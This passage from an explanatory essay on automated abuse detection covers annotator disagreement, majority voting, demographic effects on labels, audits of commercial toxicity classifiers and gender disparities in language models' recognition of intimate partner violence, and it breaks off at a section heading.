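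Binns and colleagues chose gender for convenience and say they did not set out to show anything general about men and women. Most of the comments in their study had nothing to do with gender. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) at Google and Jigsaw matched annotators to content more closely. They collected 25,500 news comments, of which a third mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people and the rest neither. Five African American raters, five LGBTQ raters and five raters from neither group rated each comment.

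The average differences were small. The odds that an LGBTQ rater would call a comment toxic were about 4% higher than for the control group, and African American raters did not differ significantly from the control group. The gap was wider for threats, where the odds were 22% higher among LGBTQ raters and 40% higher among African American raters. African American raters were slightly less likely than the control group to call a comment an insult.

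A small average difference between groups can hide large disagreements that cancel out. On about 12% of comments, a specialised group's average toxicity rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale, about equally often in each direction. One commenter remarked that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another comment read "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family". Four of the five control raters called it toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did. The control raters may have noticed the words "fear" and "gay" and missed the sympathy.

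But some of that 12% must be due to chance. With only five raters in each group, two groups drawn from the same population would also sometimes disagree sharply, and Goyal and colleagues had no second control group to show how often. Better evidence is that 71% of the comments on which a specialised group and the control group sharply disagreed mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those on which they agreed exactly.

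The recruitment process may have made the groups more alike. Candidates answered 50 test questions, with an explanation after each wrong answer, and the recruiting company kept the highest scorers. Goyal and colleagues left out ambiguous questions about the two identities to avoid imposing an answer, but the test still favoured people who already agreed with its writers about toxicity in general.

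Classifiers trained on the three sets of labels gave mixed results. Goyal and colleagues measured the chance that a model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. On HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate speech, the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels scored 0.79, the control model 0.75 and the model trained on African American raters' labels 0.71. On ordinary news comments, the LGBTQ model came last. But general annotators had labelled those comments, so the LGBTQ model would lose points wherever LGBTQ raters disagreed with them, even if the LGBTQ raters were right.

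Later work confirms that the direction varies. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from annotators in the group that a text is about with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content targeting Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content targeting Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than annotators from those groups did. Recruiting insiders could therefore reduce misses for one group and wrong flags for another.

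### The victim's own label

Someone who shares a victim's identity still has no first-hand knowledge of what happened. *You Don't Know How I Feel* (Kim, Razi and colleagues, 2021) gets closer to the victim by using posts from TalkLife, a support site used mostly by young people. Writers there file each post under one of more than thirty topics. Kim and colleagues took 2,000 posts, of which the writers had filed 1,200 under Bullying and the rest under Mental Health, Family, Friends or Relationships. They left out posts that used the word "bully" or a variant of it.

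Five students then sorted the same posts without knowing how the writers had filed them. They had all experienced bullying or seen other people's accounts of it, so they seemed well suited to the task. They counted 535 posts as bullying. They disagreed about 352 posts and settled those in a two-hour workshop, where they wrote a rule to label a post "not bullying" if they weren't sure it was about harassment. This was a reasonable way to finish the job, but it meant that doubtful cases were decided against the writer.

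Classifiers trained on the two sets of labels reflected the difference between them. The best model trained on the writers' choices caught about 72% of the posts that writers had filed under Bullying, while the best one trained on the students' labels caught about 29%. When the students' model flagged a post, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% for the writers' model. The students' model missed a post in which the writer said they were tired of being picked on and that the constant pain was why they cut themselves. It seems to have treated sadness as a sign of a mental health post.

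Kim and colleagues used the writers' topics as the correct answers in the test, which favours the model that learned from writers. A topic is also only a rough guide to what a writer believes. For example, one writer posted angrily under Bullying that a short skirt does not give anyone permission to touch the wearer. The writer may have been describing an assault, or stating an opinion and picking the closest heading. Kim and colleagues admit that the topic can't capture a victim's full interpretation. But the students saw fewer than half as many cases of bullying as the writers did, and imprecise topic choices seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

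### What a majority vote does to a minority view

When annotators disagree, dataset makers usually take a majority vote. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that use a simple majority rule and 27 that bring in additional annotators. More than half of the datasets (78) include no information about who the annotators were. Only seven mention annotators' earlier experience with the subject, social media or online abuse.

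Suppose one person in five would see the woman's forty-first message as abuse, and five annotators, drawn at random, each judge it independently. The chance that exactly k of them see abuse is

C(5, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(5 − k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of five. A majority needs three, four or five of them, so the makers have to add three terms:

| Annotators who see abuse | Calculation | Chance |
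|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² | 0.0512 |
| 4 | 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 | 0.0064 |
| 5 | 1 × 0.2⁵ | 0.0003 |
| 3 or more | sum | 0.0579 |

Suppose five randomly chosen annotators label a message by majority vote. If one person in five would recognise the message as abusive, it gets the label "abusive" about 5.8% of the time. If four in five would, it gets the label about 94.2% of the time. A fourfold difference in how many people see the abuse becomes a sixteenfold difference in how often the message is labelled abusive.

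With more annotators, a majority would be even less likely to recognise the abuse of the man. Four-fifths of the population don't see it, and a larger sample reflects the population more faithfully, so with eleven annotators instead of five the chance of a majority falls to about 1.2%. Yet there is a 67% chance that at least one of five annotators sees the abuse, and the vote usually discards that judgement. Some researchers now build models that keep each annotator's judgement instead of taking a vote.

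Majority voting is still useful because it filters out careless mistakes. If one annotator in five misreads a harmless message as abusive, a majority of five repeats the mistake only 5.8% of the time. But if only one annotator in five recognises a message as abusive, because they have lived through something similar, a majority of five will also label it abusive only 5.8% of the time, since voting counts both judgments the same way.

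Each real annotator also labels many messages. In the study by Davani and colleagues, 18 research assistants labelled about 5,100 posts each. In a group that small, a single hiring decision can determine whether anyone recognises a particular kind of abuse, and that affects thousands of labels.

### How well does identity predict a label?

Gender, race and sexuality are weak predictors of any one annotator's ratings, which undercuts the case for hiring annotators by these traits until the right people hold the majority. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten sets of subjective labels and calculated how much of the variation in ratings could be explained by what was known about the annotators, mostly traits such as age, gender and race, and in some cases attitudes. These facts never explained more than about 11% of the variation, and they explained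 4.5% for the larger set of posts collected by Sap and colleagues. The same kind of information explained 72% of the variation in how Americans said they voted in 2012.

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) found a similar share for sexism in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*. Annotators' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region accounted for about 8% of the variation in labels on English and Spanish tweets, and the tweet's content mattered far more.

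Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether annotators' demographic traits help a model predict their individual ratings. They trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 people rated comments for toxicity, then added a component for the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. This did not significantly improve the predictions, which were no better than when the researchers assigned people to groups at random. The fallacy in the title is the assumption that what holds for a group on average holds for each of its members. For example, women may on average rate a kind of post more severely than men, but a particular woman may rate it more leniently than most men.

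In this test, the model had already seen at least some of each person's ratings and might have learned from them whatever the group could add. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) therefore included people whose ratings the model had never seen. Its five datasets covered offensiveness, the safety of chatbot conversations, politeness, intimacy and sentiment. For the new people, adding age, gender, race and education barely improved predictions over using the text alone. These traits did help for people whose ratings the model had seen, but mainly for those with a combination of traits that nobody else in the test set shared, so the model was in effect using the combination to identify individuals.

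Other evidence does link annotators' judgements to their demographics. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) looked only at polarised comments, on which annotators divide into opposing camps. It linked polarisation to ethnicity in all but one of the toxicity and hate speech datasets it tested, and it describes both ethnicity and gender as consistent causes. Averages also differ between groups. In *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (2025), for instance, human annotators aged 18 to 22 identified sexism less often than older ones.

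Both results can be true, because a group could see one uncommon kind of abuse very differently from everyone else and barely affect a share of variation calculated over 100,000 comments. Most posts in a toxicity dataset have nothing to do with any particular annotator's life. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that they used a broad notion of toxicity, and they expected traits to help more where the comments are about the annotators' own groups.

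Annotators' attitudes to a particular post predict their toxicity ratings better than their traits do. *Who and What?* (2026) divided its data in three ways, and only two annotator characteristics predicted the ratings in all three: whether the person was fine with seeing the post, and whether they thought the platform should remove it. This is less informative than it sounds, since someone who wants a post removed has more or less already called it toxic. Having been a target of toxic comments also affected ratings, but only in combination with the annotator's opinion of technology.

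### Whom to recruit

How much it helps to recruit annotators by identity depends on how strongly identity predicts judgement. Suppose makers recruit five people whose identity raises the chance that each recognises the man's message as abusive from 20% to 30%. A majority would then label it abusive about 16% of the time, nearly three times as often as before, but five such messages in six would still get the wrong label. If the five came from a group in which 80% would recognise the message, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. Three people from that group alongside two ordinary annotators would give a correct majority about 65% of the time. Since traits predict so little, recruiting by identity alone will probably come closer to the first case for most kinds of abuse.

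Choosing annotators by demographic group also doesn't suit atypical victims very well. Most of the workers who labelled the Wikipedia comments and gave their gender were men, so a shortage of male annotators doesn't explain why a man's case might go unrecognised. One man interviewed about the support site HeartMob had his reputation destroyed by a former associate. He needed somebody who knew what a smear does to a career, and hiring more white men in their forties would have been a very inefficient way to find that person.

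Makers could instead test candidate annotators on a few messages from confirmed cases of unusual abuse, with enough context to judge them, and hire some of those who recognise the abuse. Asking about past experience would help too, although the students in the study by Kim and colleagues show that general familiarity with bullying is not enough. Makers would also need to change the voting rule, because three ordinary annotators could still outvote two who recognise the abuse.

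Choosing raters by identity still makes sense when the content is about a group. Goyal and colleagues recommend including raters from the group when comments mention it, at least to check whether opinions differ. This burdens the raters, who have to read attacks on people like themselves. Goyal and colleagues tried to limit the exposure by drawing no more than 30% of the comments from those that Perspective scored above 0.6. As a result, a tool with the faults described above influenced which comments the raters saw.

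### Language models as annotators

A platform can now get labels from a large language model instead of recruiting annotators. Researchers hoped that the model could also supply diverse views if prompted to answer as, say, a 30-year-old Black woman with a degree. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on sexist tweets with four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, using 56 combinations of traits taken from the human annotators. The instruction often did not bring the model's labels closer to people's, and sometimes made them worse.

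Those models are old by now, and a current one may well imitate people better, but it still can't learn more from a person's traits than the traits reveal. Hu and Collier tested this directly with survey questions and found that models imitated people well where traits strongly predicted the answers, while knowing the traits helped very little where they didn't. In most labelling tasks, traits don't strongly predict the answers. A model could do better with examples of how a particular person has labelled before, as Orlikowski and colleagues found, but getting those examples requires recruiting that person.

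Several answers from one model are also a poor substitute for several people. In *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* (2025), researchers imitated the annotators of each tweet by querying a model six times with different ages and genders. The calculation above, which gave at least a 67% chance that one or more of five random people would object, assumed that annotators judge independently. Six answers from one model come from the same training, so if the model reads a woman's fortieth message to a man as a jealous complaint, it will probably do so under most of the six descriptions.

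Some values get in through the model's training. If its developers removed whatever Perspective flagged from its training text, or trained it on past moderators' decisions, as Meta has partly done, it starts with the view of abuse built into Perspective or held by those moderators. Other values get in through the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues note that newer moderation models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let whoever writes the prompt choose the definition. That person could add a sentence about repeated contact from a former partner and help the man more than a thousand new labels would. A colleague could delete the sentence just as easily a month later. Hartmann and colleagues find that people track prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models, and they want researchers who use a language model to judge toxicity to disclose its settings and prompt.

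## Which abuse do detectors miss, and whose words do they wrongly flag?

Researchers have tested abuse detectors mostly on hate speech, so the best figures on missed abuse concern attacks on groups. Much less is known about harassment by someone the victim knows. The hate speech figures are still useful because detectors can miss other abuse for the same reasons, such as polite wording or a meaning that depends on who is speaking.

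### Abuse without abusive words

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five detectors that websites can use instead of building their own: Perspective and those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The tests ran between March and August 2024 and used more than five million queries. Half of the texts in each test collection were hateful and half were harmless. In some collections, the hateful texts were mainly openly hostile. Others contained implicit hate, which belittles a group without slurs, threats or swearing. One example claims that people's worth depends on how much melanin they have in their skin.

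The table compares two of the collections, one of 50,000 long comments with open hostility and one of 7,800 implicit sentences, partly machine-written.

| Service | Open hate: misses | Open hate: wrong flags | Implicit hate: misses | Implicit hate: wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 20.4% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
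| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

All five services missed a larger share of the implicit hate than of the open hate. Perspective missed three quarters of the implicit hate, and Amazon's service, which did best on the open comments, missed half. Google's service missed almost none of the open hate, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. In another collection of implicit hate, taken from real posts, the services missed between 22% and 55%, so the problem isn't limited to machine-written sentences.

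To find out why, Hartmann and colleagues hid words in various combinations and measured how the score changed. Words like "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful sentences. Two of the researchers then went through 1,086 misses. Depending on the service, implicit wording accounted for 19% to 28% of them. In another 8% to 15%, the writer had referred to the target by a paraphrase that the service didn't recognise. The researchers considered 7% to 12% of the supposed misses harmless, contrary to the dataset's labels, so the true miss rates are probably a little lower than those in the table.

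*Latent Hatred* (2021) categorized 100 cases of hate speech that its best model missed. In 19 of them, the hate came from an implied link between two phrases, as when a writer says they like a man "and he's white". Idioms accounted for 17, irony for 15 and coded symbols for 15.

Large language models still miss more hate when it is implicit. *ImpScore* (2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's moderation tool all caught less hate the more implicit it was. *SoftHateBench* (2026) used software to rewrite openly hateful positions as reasonable-sounding arguments, producing 4,745 items about 28 target groups. Older classifiers, general-purpose language models and models built for safety all did worse on these arguments than on the openly hateful versions.

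Some of these misses are debatable. A calm argument for excluding a group may not break any platform's rules, and *SoftHateBench* describes the hostility it tests as policy-compliant. A platform that wants to allow political argument might not want its detector to flag such posts. That defence is harder to make for the woman's message about the man's light. Free debate doesn't justify a former partner watching a man's windows, but a detector that relies on hostile words will find none in her message.

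### Harm that builds up

Both *Lost in Moderation* and the other large audit described below scored one text at a time, so they can't show how often software misses abuse made up of many mild messages. This is probably the biggest gap in the evidence about victims of stalking and abusive partners.

Invented figures show how much a detector loses by looking at one message. Suppose that someone who is harassing a former partner is 1.3 times as likely to send a given sour but polite message as someone who is merely upset. Suppose also that the odds of harassment, before anyone reads anything, are 1 to 1,000. One message raises them to 1.3 to 1,000, which no platform would act on. If each message counted as separate evidence, forty-one messages would multiply the odds by 1.3 forty-one times:

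1.3⁴¹ ≈ 47,000

The odds that this is harassment would then be about 47 to 1. But the messages are not independent evidence, since one bad week can produce a dozen of them. If the forty-one messages were worth only ten independent ones, the odds would rise about fourteenfold, to 14 to 1,000. That is still too low for a platform to delete anything, but it may justify asking a person to review the messages.

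Counting messages isn't enough without knowing who the two people are. Forty-one texts about a light left on could come from a flatmate who pays the electricity bill rather than an abuser. For *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024), Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues held design workshops with 18 people, including moderators, experts on online hate and people who regretted messages they had sent. The participants imagined a phone keyboard that warns users before they send a toxic message. Their discussions repeatedly returned to context, from the relationship between the two people to histories of oppression. The workshops didn't test any detector, so they provide evidence about what judging a message requires, but not about how often software gets it wrong.

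Platforms use some context of this kind. For sexually harassing contact, Meta considers whether the recipient reported or blocked the sender, expressed discomfort or asked for the contact to stop, according to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*. These signals are sensible, but they all come from the victim, so they are missing when a man is afraid to answer or doesn't yet think of the messages as abuse.

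Giving software the whole conversation would help with all this, but the software would then read many innocent conversations. Software on the user's own phone, like the imagined keyboard, could at least work in encrypted chats without showing them to a platform. But Warner and colleagues found that people might use its warnings to get round detection, by rewording a message until the warning disappears. In a trial on Twitter that they cite, users who saw a prompt before posting an offensive tweet deleted it 9% of the time and revised it 22% of the time. Most of those revisions presumably made the tweet kinder, but a determined harasser could use the same prompt to learn which words to avoid.

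### Intent that the text does not show

Platform rules often depend on what the author meant. TikTok's definition of hate speech covers content that "intends to or does attack" a group, and Instagram may allow hateful words if the person sharing them wants to challenge them. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* argues that detectors can't reliably infer intent from a short text, and that the people who build training data often ignore it. In its example, the open classifier ToxicBERT mistook a joke about killing a housemate over the dishes for a threat.

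The dishes sentence was wrongly flagged, but the same weakness makes detectors miss abuse when a hostile writer uses friendly words. Irony gives a rough idea of how often this happens, since an ironic writer means something other than what the words say. It accounted for 15 of the 100 misses in *Latent Hatred*. That count comes from a 2021 model and public posts by strangers, but between former partners, a threat can depend on something only the two of them know, such as what happened the last time she asked who was there.

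Annotators who see a whole conversation may still interpret it differently, so more context can make labels better informed but less consistent. Basing a rule on effects rather than intent can avoid part of this difficulty. The invented policy against "repeated unwanted contact that intimidates a person" can apply even if the woman sincerely believes she is trying to win him back. The platform has to establish that the contact is unwanted and that it frightens him, and he can tell the platform about both.

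### Victims and grounds that the policy leaves out

Sometimes a detector works exactly as its makers intended and still misses abuse. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from 21 September 2022. It then tested the best publicly available classifiers and the large language model GPT-5.1 on these tweets. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% were merely offensive, meaning profane or aggressive but not aimed at a protected group, such as a religious or ethnic minority.

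An audit of hate speech detection has to count a flag on an aggressive tweet as wrong if the tweet doesn't target a protected group. Some of these tweets may still be abuse, because an aggressive tweet aimed at one person can be harassment, which a different rule covers. When Hartmann and colleagues sorted 928 wrong flags by cause, 2% to 9% fell into a category for targets that aren't protected. Training a detector to stop making these errors improves it at detecting hate speech, but someone whose former partner insults them for reasons unrelated to any group may lose whatever protection the errors gave them. A platform could avoid this by also running a good harassment detector.

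The rule for intimate images can leave people out in another way. The deepfake that the Oversight Board told Meta to remove from Instagram was an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A day after someone posted it, Meta's software flagged it as possibly harmful and likely to spread, but it never reached human review. Two users then reported it, and one of them, a friend of the woman, also appealed, but no reviewer saw the reports or the appeal. Meta's specialists looked at the video only when the Board raised the case. They found no violation and limited the video to adults.

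Meta's rule against non-consensual intimate images required a sign that the woman had not consented. A vengeful caption counted, as did confirmation from the police, the media or an organisation representing survivors. So did a report from the woman herself or somebody with the same name, but not one from a friend. Meta told the Oversight Board that the same video would have broken the rule if the woman had reported it, but she had already closed her account.

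Meta's reason was that it can't check whether a stranger who claims to speak for the person in a video really does, and false claims could bring down images that consenting adults had chosen to share. The Board answered that an AI-generated sexualised impersonation is non-consensual by default, and that users should be able to name trusted friends who can report for them. Better recognition of underwear would have made no difference, because nothing in the video showed her refusal. Recognising that the video was AI-generated would have helped only if the rule had treated that as a sign of non-consent.

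In a case from November 2026, the videos depicted no real person who could report them. *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches* (Dupré, 2026) describes Facebook accounts devoted to near-photorealistic AI videos of older male coaches touching young female athletes in gyms and dance studios. Some of the athletes look like teenagers, and they smile and giggle as if the touching were normal. Users reported the videos, and Meta replied that they didn't violate its standards. Meta reversed that decision after Dupré's outlet, Futurism, followed up.

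A report from an ordinary user and a question from a journalist got different answers about the same kind of video, and the reversal is good evidence that Meta later judged its first answers wrong. The case doesn't show whether software or people gave those first answers. A classifier might have scored a smiling athlete as harmless, or a reviewer with a few seconds for each report might have seen an ordinary stretching exercise. The case also doesn't show how often Meta gives such answers, because journalists tend to write about the ones that went badly.

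### Languages and formats

Detectors also do worse in some languages. In the tests by Tonneau and colleagues, they did particularly poorly outside the European languages. English has more training data than most languages, but the results for it were worse than those for several other European languages, so the amount of training data can't be the whole explanation.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people review those at the top. With about 1,000 moderators, the system prevented most of the engagement with hateful tweets in German. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators for a similar result, partly because the detector was weaker and partly because there were more tweets to review. With Twitter's reported staffing, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated in the simulation. Spanish speakers could therefore have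 gone unprotected mainly because Twitter had hired too few moderators, however good the software was.

Twitter left more hateful tweets online than the limits of its software can explain. Five months after the tweets appeared, 80% of the hateful ones were still online. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, but hateful tweets with explicit violence were not detectably more likely to disappear than neutral ones. The data cover a single day before Elon Musk bought the company, so they are a poor guide to X today. They do show that a hateful post's survival is weak evidence that a detector missed it.

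For formats other than text, the evidence here consists of individual cases, not rates. The Instagram deepfake carried no label because, when it was posted, Meta was not yet checking videos at scale for the hidden metadata that can mark a file as AI-generated, and the person who posted it didn't declare it. A detector that scores only written comments would have had even less information, because the abuse was entirely in the picture.

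### Wrong flags on the speech of people who face abuse

A detector that relies on hostile words will also flag people who use those words for other purposes. Many of these people are themselves targets of abuse.

In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that hate speech labels were more strongly associated with surface markers of African American English than with those of what they called white-aligned English. A detector can learn this bias even if its programmers have no hostile intent. If annotators label harmless posts in the dialect as offensive a little too often, training raises the weight of the dialect's typical words and spellings, and every later post that contains them gets a higher abuse score. Words that merely name a group, such as "gay", can acquire a high score in the same way.

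Dialect accounted for between 1% (Google) and 7% (Amazon and OpenAI) of the wrong flags that Hartmann and colleagues sorted. These shares come from two collections and depend on how many dialect posts the collections contained, so they don't show how likely a speaker of the dialect is to have a harmless post flagged.

Reclaimed slurs are harder, because the same post can be an insult from one writer and a greeting from another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 100 posts for each of three slurs (the n-word, the b-word and an anti-gay slur they call the f-word). They asked 21 people from the communities concerned whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech. Each annotator answered twice, once assuming the writer belonged to the targeted group and once assuming they did not.

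Chance and colleagues then compared the share of annotators who would report a post with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For posts containing the n-word, the two matched fairly well if the author was not Black, with an average gap of 0.14, but the gap was 0.42 if the author was Black. Perspective gave every post containing the word a score of at least 0.40. The posts on which annotators and Perspective differed most included a paraphrased song lyric and a remark about smoking that used the f-slur in its British sense of a cigarette.

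The annotators often disagreed, though. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than random, their average agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Only six people judged the n-word posts, and Chance and colleagues had recruited all the annotators through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. With so much disagreement, nobody can call a particular flag wrong in the way they can with the cigarettes. The gap of 0.42 is less affected by this problem than any single case because it is an average over posts.

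In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang tested newer systems on the same posts in place of Perspective. WildGuard, a safety model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. It was designed for requests to chatbots, so it was poorly suited to this task, but a platform could easily use it the same way. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation tool beat that figure, and only after the researchers supplied definitions.

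ShieldGemma, Google's safety model, improved a good deal when the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Much of the gain came from flagging fewer posts of both kinds, at the risk of missing more real abuse. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are no longer current, and newer ones may interpret context better.

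The third group of wrong flags affects victims most directly because it includes people who repeat abuse to report or answer it. Suppose a woman posts: "My ex wrote that nobody would miss me if I died. Who do I tell?" Her post repeats the cruel words of the original and adds only a few others, so a system that adds up evidence from words will score it nearly as high as the message she received. If that message was private, no system may ever have scored it, and her post could be the only one flagged.

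HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, had already exposed this fault. Each group of sentences tested one ability, such as handling negation or recognising when someone quotes a slur to object to it. Perspective made fewer errors than the research models of the time, but it still performed poorly on counterspeech (replies that challenge hate), negation and reclaimed slurs. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues three years later, counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of the wrong flags for each of the five services. Tonneau and colleagues also found that classifiers flagged tweets that quoted or mentioned hate.

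A wrong flag of this kind can silence the person the system should protect. The platform may remove her question, and with it the answers from people who could have helped. Instagram allows hateful speech shared to raise awareness, but it asks people to make that intent clear, which is a lot to expect of a frightened person. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which disabled people whose posts had been wrongly removed began to censor themselves and withdrew from platforms, and Chance and colleagues describe Black users who avoid certain words for the same reason. The man with the forty-one messages could suffer both errors. If he posted a few of the worst to ask whether other people found them normal, the platform might remove his post and leave her messages in his inbox.

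### What a lower threshold buys

A detector's overall detection rate can hide how much atypical abuse it misses. Suppose that, of 10,000 items, 950 are typical abuse, 50 are atypical abuse and 9,000 are harmless. A detector that catches 92% of the typical cases and 30% of the atypical ones catches 889 of the 1,000 abusive items, or 88.9%, but misses 35 of the 50 atypical cases. A platform that learns of this can lower its threshold for flagging, but it may then flag more harmless items.

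Suppose the platform now lowers the threshold until it catches 60% of the atypical cases. Suppose this also raises recall for typical abuse to 96% and the false-positive rate from 2% to 6%.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Typical abuse caught (of 950) | 874 | 912 |
| Atypical abuse caught (of 50) | 15 | 30 |
| All abuse caught (of 1,000) | 889 | 942 |
| Wrong flags (of 9,000 harmless items) | 180 | 540 |

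Lowering the threshold catches 15 more atypical cases and adds 360 wrong flags, or 24 for each of the 15. It also catches 38 more typical cases, which makes about seven wrong flags per extra case overall. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag does and who is wrongly flagged. Showing seven people a brief warning by mistake is a small harm compared with helping one victim, but suspending seven accounts by mistake is not. If the detector gives high scores to dialect, reclaimed slurs and quoted threats, many of the new wrong flags will fall on people who face abuse themselves.

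On an actual platform the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones would be far worse, because abuse is rarer than one item in ten. Tonneau and colleagues found that about 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or 29 in 10,000. Among 10,000 tweets, a false-positive rate of 2% would therefore produce about 199 wrong flags and at most 29 correct ones. A rate of 6% would produce about 598 wrong flags. In their tests, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. GPT-5.1, which gave a verdict without a score, caught much of the hate only by also flagging many tweets that were not hateful.

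A detector that ranks sentences fairly well can still miss much of the abuse if its threshold is badly set. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective missed 75% of the implicit hate, yet when given one hateful and one harmless sentence from that collection, it scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences, so the threshold was probably far too high for text of this kind. The websites that use these services choose their own thresholds, and Hartmann and colleagues want the providers to give the websites better guidance.

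Ranking also lets a platform avoid a single all-or-nothing cut-off. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included half of the hateful ones, and that share is small enough for people to read a useful part of it. They estimate that reviewing English tweets this way could prevent 80% of the exposure to hate for about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. In the invented example, the platform could keep acting automatically above the original threshold and send everything between the two thresholds to reviewers. The reviewers would receive 413 items, 53 of them abusive, so about one in eight would need action. The lower threshold would lead to the removal of a harmless post only if a reviewer made a mistake.

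This works only for abuse that scores above the lower threshold. The woman's forty-first message scored 0.22, and a threshold low enough to catch it would overwhelm the platform's staff with ordinary conversation. A reviewer who saw only that message might still take it for a jealous complaint, as two of the three annotators did, and clear it.

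## Do language models recognise abuse when the victim is not the expected one?

The man with the forty-one messages might never report them to a platform, but he could paste them into a chatbot and ask whether this is normal. A classifier's score usually stays inside the company, whereas he would read the chatbot's answer himself. If language models recognise abuse less readily when a woman does it to a man, the chatbot could wrongly tell him that her behaviour is normal.

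Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) tested whether the genders of victim and perpetrator affect how language models detect abuse in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*. They selected 475 posts from a relationship-advice forum on Reddit. Each post involved exactly two people, a clear victim (the person posting) and a clear perpetrator, and gave the gender of both. Women with male partners wrote 228 of the posts, men with female partners 202, and people in same-sex couples only 45. The researchers then used a program to change the pronouns, names, family words and gender tags, so that every story existed in all four gender pairings of victim and perpetrator. A model that relied only on the behaviour described would give the same answer for all four versions.

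Gemini 3, Grok 3, Llama 4 and an OpenAI model answered the same questions about each of the 1,900 texts. They judged whether the relationship was romantic, whether the post was about cheating, and whether it described intimate partner violence, which covers physical, sexual, psychological and economic harm by a current or former partner. They also identified which of six kinds of unhealthy behaviour were present, and judged whether the perpetrator seemed to intend to exert power and control and whether either partner showed the effects of abuse. The table gives the share of posts for which each model answered "yes" to the question about partner violence. "Unclear" did not count as "yes".

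| Victim and perpetrator | Grok 3 | Gemini 3 | OpenAI model | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, male partner | 19.7% | 32.3% | 16.2% | 31.1% |
| Man, female partner | 16.4% | 31.5% | 12.2% | 30.6% |
| Woman, female partner | 16.1% | 35.5% | 14.8% | 40.1% |
| Man, male partner | 19.9% | 35.5% | 17.1% | 36.3% |

Prama and colleagues conclude that a man with a female partner may need stronger evidence before a model recognises that he is being abused. All four models did answer "yes" less often for such a man than for a woman with a male partner, but the gap is only 4 percentage points (about 19 posts) for the OpenAI model and half a point (about two posts) for Llama. Llama's largest gap, 9.5 points, is between women with female partners and men with female partners, so it doesn't compare these men with women who have male partners. Llama's answers about power and control are better evidence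 for that comparison. Llama identified an intention to control in 31.9% of the stories when a man mistreated a woman, and in 21.7% when the roles were reversed.

### What an odds ratio of 0.504 means

Prama and colleagues also fitted a regression, which estimates how much each person's gender shifts the odds of a "yes". The odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of any other answer. The regression gives every story its own starting level, because some stories look abusive whoever is in them:

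log odds of "yes" = story's own level + a (if the victim is female) + b (if the perpetrator is female) + c (if both are)

The baseline is a man with a male partner. For the OpenAI model, b corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.504, so changing the boyfriend in a man's story to a girlfriend roughly halves the odds that the model identifies partner violence.

The regression estimate sounds much bigger than a drop from 17.1% to 12.2%, which cuts the odds by only about a third. Both figures are right, because the regression describes the shift for a single story, while the percentages average over all 475 stories. Most stories get the same answer in every version, so the shift matters most for the borderline ones.

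The ratio also doesn't compare the man with a woman who has a male partner. To make that comparison, the ratio for a female perpetrator has to be divided by the ratio for a female victim. The result is 0.56 (0.504 / 0.906) for the OpenAI model, 0.75 for Grok, 0.96 for Gemini and 0.98 for Llama. The OpenAI model and Grok therefore treat the man noticeably worse than the woman, and Gemini and Llama hardly do, at least when the question is simply whether there is violence. Prama and colleagues give no significance test for this comparison.

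### Reading the results critically

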